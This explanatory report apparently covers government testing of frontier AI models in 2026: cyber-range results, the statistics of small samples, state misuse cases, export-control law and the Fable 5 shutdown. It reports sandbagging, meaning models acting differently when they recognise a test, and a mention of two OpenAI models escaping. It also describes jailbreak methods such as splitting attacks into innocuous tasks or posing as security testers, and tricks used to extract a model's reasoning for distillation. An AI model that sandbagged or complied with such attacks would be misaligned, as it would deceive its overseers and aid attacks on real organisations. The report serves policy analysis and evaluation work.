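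CAISI can also use the scale to estimate how far one country's models trail another's. It found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and the two institutes still ranked it first among open-weight models in June, so the best open-weight model was then roughly four months behind a leading American one. In May, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier on a broader mix of hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

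All these CAISI reports cover Chinese models that were already on the market. CAISI has not published comparable reports on its pre-release reviews of American models, so its public methods are a better guide to those reviews than its public scores.

### Practice networks

Breaking into a company usually takes many linked steps on different machines, and a model that is good at single puzzles may fail to complete them. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives this as one reason the institute began building its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. Puzzles were also unrealistic and rarely included the monitoring that defenders use.

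AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a planted attack route of 32 steps, from scouting the network to gaining full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested a month later, finished twice as often.

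| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | not given |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 28.5 |

The average number of steps is useful because it measures partial progress. Opus 4.6 typically got halfway through the attack, but it would look harmless if the test counted only takeovers.

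All the scores depend on what the testers gave the model to work with. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on this range, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Testers also choose the instructions and the surrounding software that lets a model run commands, keep notes and recover from errors. Elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do, matters because a poor set-up makes a capable model look weak, and no one can tell from the score alone that the set-up was at fault.

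AISI said the Mythos result showed that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside. It could not say for sure how Mythos would do against well-defended networks, because nobody was defending the range and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, Mythos also failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. The failure was little evidence about its ability to carry out industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range. The May version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

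### Zero Energy

AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to fill the gap. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the results.

Zorz (2026) describes the test network in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. It has three separate Windows account systems, for corporate staff, management and research. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software watches each machine for malicious activity. The model started on a computer that had standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but it had no password. AISI told the model to take control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password, and gave it no hints.

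GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models ran experiments on the network's defences and built their own tools when the usual ones failed, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

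The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. The result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching the network, and a real team might disconnect a model before it completed 15 hours of detectable activity.

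Some differences made the test harder than an attack on a real company. A typical company has cloud services, old equipment and employees who click on links, all of which give an attacker more ways in. The models also had no internet access. Zero Energy is fairly strong evidence of what these models can do inside a small, well-configured network, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against real companies.

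OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. The rating suggests how an evaluator can turn a cyber-range result into a yes-or-no decision, though the NSA's threshold could be stricter or looser.

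### Biological, chemical and other tests

CAISI's testing list includes dual-use dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Evaluators have to use substitutes for these tests, unlike on a hacking range, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to help make a real pathogen and see whether it spreads. They can ask questions that only specialists can answer, have the model find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or test it on work with a harmless organism that needs similar techniques.

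A model's answers alone don't show that it would help someone cause harm, because a person may get a perfect explanation of a procedure and still lack the equipment or practical skill to carry it out. So evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it. In the best-controlled version, they divide volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare their results on a safe task. The group without the model should have search engines and textbooks, because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of information that anyone could find.

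Uplift also matters for hacking, because a skilled person who can correct a model's mistakes might achieve more than either could alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Methods for measuring uplift are still being developed. On 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the agencies now use in these documents. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

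The presentation also lists tests of whether outsiders can attack an AI agent, a model that takes actions by itself. Such an agent might follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email. The danger is to the model's user, so a model could pass every weapons test and still be unsafe to use on an office network.

### What ten attempts can prove

A model that fails a hacking test ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, which equals 0.05 when p is about 26%. A model that would succeed one time in four has about a 6% chance of failing all ten attempts, and one that would succeed one time in ten has about a 35% chance.

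An attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. With a success rate of 10%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 20 attempts would cost about $3,400. Seeing no success in ten attempts should therefore give a reviewer little reassurance, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

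Real attempts are not fully independent. A company that notices the first attack may block the next 19, and a model that lacks some necessary skill will fail every time. The simple calculation is more accurate when an attacker targets 20 different companies, because a company that catches one attempt may not warn the others in time.

Safeguards raise a similar problem. If each attempt to get past GPT-6 Astra's refusals had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. In practice, OpenAI may notice the repeated attempts and restrict the account, and the model probably refuses some requests every time while nearly always answering others. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate above 90% is not enough by itself.

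Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview's three takeovers in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the April and May versions were equally good, the May version would still lead by a gap as large as six to three almost one time in five by chance. However, the May version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed, and this makes a real improvement much more likely.

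Reviewers can show that a model is dangerous much faster than they can show it is safe, because they need fewer repetitions. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible under the test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% on that network, again at 95% confidence.

### What fits into 30 days

If a model fails all 29 attempts at a task, reviewers can rule out a success rate of 10% or higher at 95% confidence. To rule out 1% or higher, they need 299 straight failures. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 29 such runs back to back would take more than 51 days. With 19 copies of the network running in parallel, reviewers could complete 299 runs in 30 days for around $130,000 in computing costs. A government could afford that, provided it has the range ready.

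AISI took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range, and two models beat it the first time AISI used it. (Some press coverage compared those five months with GPT-6.2 Astra's best time of about five hours, but Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it.) An agency therefore can't wait until it receives a model to start designing a harder test. It needs one in reserve that no current model can solve, and it has to keep replacing that test as models improve.

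Reviewers also need time for elicitation. They may need a week to discover that a model works better with different tools, and then they must repeat the earlier tests. If the developer fixes a safeguard in the third week, reviewers may have only a few days left to test the new version. A sensible schedule would put the ability tests first, since these do not need the finished product, and save the safeguard tests for a version close to the one customers will get.

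If a developer offers less than the full 30 days, reviewers have to rely more on the company's own results. In September, *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) reported doubts about whether the government can check such results at all.

### Models that act differently in tests

A practice network looks artificial. It has no real employees, its files are tidy, and the task often resembles something from a hacking competition. A model that notices these clues might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse a request that it would help a real user with. Sandbagging would make the model look less capable than it is in an ability test, and extra refusals would make its safeguards look stronger than they are in a safeguard test.

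The possibility that a model is hiding its abilities mostly casts doubt on low scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, plainly wasn't hiding its ability to take over Zero Energy. When a model does surprisingly badly, testers can disguise the test better, read its transcripts for signs that it recognised the test, or train it further on similar tasks to see whether its score suddenly jumps. None of these checks is conclusive, because a model can notice a test without writing that down.

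Realistic tests have their own risk, as the escape of two OpenAI models in July showed. In October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for such cases. It advises organisations to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, check that containment works before letting the model continue, and notify the government. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called this the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where companies test models. Isolating a hacking model more strictly makes the test safer but less like the connected world in which an attacker would use the model.

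### Abilities that grow after release

A score measures what a model can do with the tools and budget the testers chose. After release, thousands of users write better instructions and build better tools for it, and some will use far more than 100 million tokens on a single target. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them.

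Developers also keep changing their models. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview just a month apart. If reviewers had examined the April version and Anthropic had then released the May version under the same name, the reviewers' findings would already have been out of date at release.

Models are improving so quickly that any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At 4.7 months, the tasks that the best models can complete would become about 16% longer during a 30-day review and more than twice as long in half a year.

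Safeguards also weaken and improve after release, as users find new jailbreaks and developers block them. OpenAI tests its newer models against old jailbreaks to make sure the jailbreaks still fail. A reviewer could do the same with a model already on sale, using some jailbreaks that no test before launch could have included because they did not exist yet.

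## What is military-intelligence misuse, and is it happening?

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In his letter, he cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would deploy the models, or would obtain them by diversion from someone else, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

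Lutnick did not describe what he feared these users would do. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Reuters described the risk in the letter as "unacceptable", the word used in the export rule Lutnick invoked. BIS sends such letters on the ground that it has found an unacceptable risk, so citing one met the rule's formal requirement but revealed almost nothing about the evidence.

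On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the finding and the technical evaluations behind it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other models on the market had the same ability, and offered to discuss the matter in a classified meeting if necessary. Officials may well have evidence they cannot publish, but outsiders have to judge the concern from public sources.

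Diversion means that an item goes to an acceptable customer and ends up with someone else. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Lawmakers Demand Answers* mentions a case that may be relevant, in which administration officials grew concerned in the weeks before the letter about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos. South Korea is a US ally, so officials were presumably worried about who else might gain access to Mythos through the company.

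### The definition in the export rules

The term "military-intelligence" comes from section 744.22 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard. The rule applies to six countries by name (Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela) and to those on two lists of embargoed states and state sponsors of terrorism.

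| Country | Organisations named in the rule |
|---|---|
| Belarus | Main Intelligence Directorate of the General Staff |
| Burma | Office of Chief of Military Security Affairs; Directorate of Signal |
| Cambodia | General Department of Research and Intelligence |
| China | Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department |
| Cuba | Directorate of Military Intelligence; Directorate of Military Counterintelligence |
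| Iran | Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps Intelligence Organization; Artesh Directorate for Intelligence |
| North Korea | Reconnaissance General Bureau |
| Russia | Main Intelligence Directorate (GRU) |
| Syria | Military Intelligence Service |
| Venezuela | General Directorate of Military Counterintelligence |

Inside these countries, the organisations the rule names are only examples, and similar bodies also count. Outside them, an organisation counts only if the rule names it, as it names the GRU. Syria may come off the list soon. The United States stopped designating it a state sponsor of terrorism on 24 August 2026, but Steptoe's *US Rescinds Syria’s State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) notes that BIS had not yet amended its rules to match.

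A military-intelligence end use covers only developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing certain military equipment, or building something into it, when the equipment is meant to support a military-intelligence end user. If access to a model counts as an export, which is disputed, even a GRU officer who only asks a model to translate a restaurant menu would fall under the definition of an end user. A private company that relies on the model to maintain military reconnaissance drones for the GRU would fall under the definition of an end use.

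Exporters need a licence if they know an item is going to such a user or use, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS can also tell a company that it needs a licence because of the risk of use or diversion, even if the company knows of no such customer, and this is the power Lutnick used.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created section 744.22 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (January 2021). Congress had told the president in 2018 to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services. BIS reasoned that such limits would have little effect if the same services could still buy American goods. An older rule, section 744.21, already covered intelligence bodies in China, Russia and Venezuela, but only for items on a list. Section 744.22 covered every item subject to the export regulations,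 so that officials could review each transaction in advance. BIS did not mention AI models in its reasons for the rule.

The definition excludes civilian intelligence agencies. China's Ministry of State Security and Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, are not part of the armed forces, so section 744.21 governs exports to them. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed wider controls on Americans' support for foreign intelligence and security services, but section 744.22 still has the narrower definition. The distinction matters because many of the best-documented cases of misuse point to civilian agencies, police forces or contractors.

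### What a model could add

A military-intelligence service already has hackers, linguists, analysts and software. A frontier model mostly lets it do more of the same work, and how much that helps depends on the task.

A large intelligence service can employ people to find software flaws or buy exploits from private brokers. But good exploits are scarce and become much less useful once defenders patch the flaws, so services have reason to save them for important targets. A service that could get a new exploit overnight, as Anthropic's engineers did with Mythos Preview, would have less reason to save them and could use them on a small parts supplier as well as a defence ministry.

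After breaking in, hackers spend hours on skilled but routine work, such as testing stolen passwords and mapping the network. Scripts can do parts of this but often fail when a network differs from the last one. A model can adapt, and one operator can supervise many copies of it at once.

Intelligence services intercept more material than their analysts can read, and have long used keyword searches and machine translation to cope. An AI model can also answer a question about the whole collection, such as which of 50,000 messages discuss a late delivery of drone parts, even if the writers use slang and never name the parts. It will miss some messages and misread others, so an analyst still has to check the originals before anyone acts on the answer.

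An intelligence officer who wants to recruit a source looks for people with debts, grievances or vulnerable relatives. Officers traditionally compile files on such people by hand. An AI model can read thousands of people's posts, suggest the most likely recruits and draft a first message in a dialect the officer doesn't speak.

Military planning probably benefits less than the other uses, at least in a large country whose armed forces already have staff officers and specialised targeting software. The model mainly helps engineers there write such software faster and gather public information to feed into it. A small or poor intelligence service may gain more from all these uses than the GRU, because the GRU can already do most of this work without help.

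### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first detailed public case came from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

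The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A human operator entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences. This got Claude to help with attacks it was trained to refuse, until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

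Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which data to steal.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. These mistakes slowed the hackers, who had to check every result, and Anthropic concluded that this was still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

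Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace and volume of requests. It estimates the share of the work Claude did, not how much more the group achieved by using it. Hackers were automating scans and password tests long before chatbots, and this group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Nobody can say how much Claude helped without knowing how many of the 30 targets the group could have breached with those tools alone.

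Outsiders also have good reason to be cautious about the account itself. Anthropic named no victims, published no network addresses or malware samples that other researchers could check, and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic sells AI, and it recommended in the same report that security teams use AI for defence. I still expect the basic facts to be right, because Anthropic could see the requests on its own service and had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure of its safeguards.

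### State-linked hacking in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, includes more information that others could check. Its strongest case concerns a Russian espionage group that attacked government, defence and intelligence bodies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations. The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days taking the system apart to learn about its hardware and suppliers.

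The group also used AI to keep its malware hidden. When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the attackers normally have to rebuild it, which takes time. This group had AI agents monitor whether the malware was being detected and keep altering it until security products no longer recognised it. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

Microsoft researchers provided some independent support in July 2026, when they described the same method of stealing data from hotel guests, in which attackers changed guest Wi-Fi settings to send guests' traffic to their own servers. Anthropic found that the group had compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi networks.

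Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have linked to the SVR. If that is correct, the hackers worked for a civilian service and were not military-intelligence end users, although they stole military secrets and attacked military-intelligence bodies.

A Chinese-speaking group is harder to classify. Its members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates. They used Claude to search network and security products for flaws around the clock, and one of their workflows flagged more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month. They also used thirteen AI agents to collect public material, including military doctrine and US military contract notices. This looks like work for an intelligence service, but the group's hands-on intrusions mostly targeted victims inside China, and Anthropic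 did not name an agency behind it. The students may have been contractors or may have been building a portfolio to sell.

OpenAI's public cases are more about propaganda and monitoring. In October 2025 it banned accounts linked to Chinese government entities, and some of those accounts had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a few accounts, probably from China, that asked about US persons and the locations of federal buildings. In June, OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) described likely Chinese accounts that made political cartoons and asked for help designing monitoring systems. None of these reports identifies a military-intelligence service.

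Each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Axios that this leaves the company with "just a glimpse". The published cases therefore probably understate how much state hackers use AI. They also overrepresent careless users, because an intelligence service that runs a model on its own machines leaves no trace with an American provider.

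### Files on people and plans for targets

The clearest examples of translation and profiling come from China's civilian security apparatus. One Chinese-speaking operator had Claude turn messages extracted from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of Uyghurs in Syria, marking people with money problems or relatives still in Xinjiang. The operator then used Claude to plan a covert recruitment effort in Syrian Arabic and translate the replies as they came in. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, but it helped enough for the operator, who spoke no Arabic, to hold the conversations.

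In another case, an Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The material included ship and aircraft transponder codes, scripts for searching satellite images, and a list of US personnel taken from the captions of military photographs. All of it was public, but compiling such material is a large part of what reconnaissance analysts do. Anthropic did not say whether the user worked for one of the two Iranian services in the export rule.

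A defence researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and calculated which to attack first. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data linked the researcher to institutions including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Another Chinese user produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently to win approval from the PLA Navy.

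These military uses are more alarming than much of the hacking, but they are weapons development and planning rather than intelligence work. An intelligence service might supply the radar locations or use the finished software, though Anthropic reported no evidence of either. The air-defence researcher connected the software to a model running on an internal network, so banning the Claude account may not have stopped the work.

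### Distillation and relayed requests

A foreign intelligence service could benefit from an American model without opening an account, by using another model distilled from it. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The answers are more useful if they include the model's reasoning, so several Chinese companies used tricks to make Claude reveal it. One had Claude "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

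Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies since February 2026. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic counted more than 23 million from Moonshot AI in the same months, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. The companies accessed Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts because Anthropic does not offer it in China. OpenAI and Google have also complained publicly about distillation.

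A distilled model, which is trained on another model's recorded answers, lacks that model's safeguards. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when few of the recorded answers concern those subjects, because general reasoning helps with them too. A military-intelligence service could run the distilled model itself or buy access to it in its own country.

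Distillation has not given Chinese models all the abilities of American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored far below the top American models on the ExploitBench hacking test in July. Some of the harvested answers may have come too late to help that model, and it might have scored even lower without any of them. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its attributions.

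Moonshot and DeepSeek opened a second route by secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. The customer wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally. This could be military counter-intelligence, and it is perhaps the closest case in the public record to the misuse Lutnick described. But the customer had chosen a Chinese model and did not know that an American one was answering.

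Requests that DeepSeek forwarded also exposed working passwords for a database of a Russian agency associated with the Defence Ministry. This gives a cautious intelligence officer a strong reason to avoid commercial chatbots altogether.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is strongest on what people asked the models to do, because providers can read the requests. It is weaker on who those people were, because they hid their identities with proxies, stolen accounts and false names. The table shows the two kinds of evidence separately and adds the use that Lutnick feared.

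| Case | Documented use | Attribution | A listed military-intelligence service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign of September 2025 | Attacks on about 30 organisations | Chinese state-sponsored group | Not established |
| Theft of drone technology | Intrusions, phishing and malware | Russian group, consistent with Midnight Blizzard | Probably a civilian service |
| Tracking of US naval forces | Targeting handbooks from public data | Iran-linked user | Not established |
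| Air-defence software | About 16 modules, with a Taiwan scenario | Researcher linked to the PLA | Apparently military research |
| Camera data from Chengdu | Analysis of one person's movements | Likely PLA-affiliated user | Not established |
| Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in a spy service's hands | No public case | None | Feared |

State-linked hackers and military researchers use American models, but there is no publicly confirmed case of a service named in section 744.22 doing so. One reason is that a provider may recognise a Russian operation, for example, from its targets and working methods without being able to tell which Russian agency pays for it.

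There is less evidence for the specific fear in Lutnick's letter. He sent it three days after Fable 5 went on sale, which left little time for misuse to be discovered. Anthropic later reported that it had found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos models through August, and that the only misuse case involving either was distillation. That is mildly reassuring, but Mythos was open only to selected organisations, Fable was unavailable for part of June, and Anthropic can report only what it detects.

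In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers that the finding of an unacceptable risk has a factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive abilities. This is reasonable, since intelligence services want tools that find and exploit flaws, and some state hackers were already using weaker versions of Claude. But the argument would apply to any model with similar abilities, so it does not explain why Lutnick singled out these two.

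Diversion is a realistic danger, judging by what criminals have tried. A Russian-speaking gang attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. It had earlier tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys. The gang tried more than a dozen routes to the Claude model, and all of them failed. A state intelligence service would have more patience and money, and each trusted partner or outside tester with early access gives it another target.

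### Would review before release help?

The documented hacking campaigns used models that were already on general sale. They happened even though Anthropic had had a testing agreement with the US government since August 2024, which shows that such an agreement is not enough to prevent them. But the campaigns are not a fair test of pre-release review, because the government has not said which of these models it examined or what it recommended.

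Reviewers could test for the weaknesses that state hackers exploited. They could claim to work for a security company, or break an attack into harmless-looking pieces, and see whether the model complies. In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a malware developer, but it did worse when the developer split the work across smaller sessions. A reviewer who tested only direct requests would have overestimated Claude's resistance to misuse.

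The weakness is harder to fix than to find, because a stricter model would also refuse real security firms. Developers can reduce the problem by checking who their customers are, but the attackers used stolen access keys, so their requests appeared to come from the legitimate owners. Testing the model cannot show how well the company will spot accounts misused in this way once the model is on sale.

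Better safeguards can still change what attackers do. Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, tried to distil Fable's hacking ability before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A review that strengthened the safeguards on one new model would mostly have pushed attackers to other models, unless other developers' models and the same developer's older ones met a similar standard.

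Giving defenders early access to new models would probably not have helped much in most of the 2026 hacking cases. Anthropic found that none of those operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly used stolen passwords, phishing and devices whose owners had not installed available patches.

The review under Executive Order 14409 also begins with a measure of hacking ability. A model could fall well below the NSA's threshold and still translate a recruiter's messages into Syrian Arabic or extract sailors' names from photo captions.

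## What happened when the government acted on that concern in June 2026?

Lutnick's letter of 12 June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide three days after its launch, and customers did not get it back until 1 July. The government had helped test the model before it went on sale. While Anthropic and the government negotiated, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, which the public had not yet used.

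### Testing and launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems designed to detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When one detects such a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders, mainly those who already had Mythos Preview.

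Outside testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they report, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another tester tried harmful requests, both on their own and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day but considered its safeguards strong enough for a general release.

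It is less clear whether the US government approved the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it did. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object. Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. At least one agency was opposed, since the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

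Security officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic over its choice of customers. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was the South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, and SK denied any link with China.

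### From a phone call to a shutdown

The order began with a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In response to them, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

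Amazon may have been testing the model partly at the government's request. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it. If that is right, the report came out of a kind of informal government review that started after the launch.

According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

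Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. But US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model. Anthropic therefore needed to know every user's nationality. An internet address may show roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and no time to build one because the order took effect immediately.

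Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but the organisations that used it probably employed foreign nationals too. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that the shutdown also served a political purpose, and the shutdown certainly made the order harder on American customers. Still, the legal risk is enough to explain the shutdown, because Anthropic could have faced penalties for leaving even one foreign user connected.

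Most of the people who lost access were not the ones Lutnick was worried about. Anthropic already barred users in China, although some had got around the ban. The MP Al Carns said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that other countries can unplug infrastructure they control.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

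David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, gave its account in a post on X, and other officials spoke to reporters anonymously. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through its own sources.

| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak unlocked | Dangerous hacking abilities | Minor flaws that other public models also find |
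| Warning before the order | Hours of talks on Friday | A 90-minute deadline, with no earlier mention of a national security threat |
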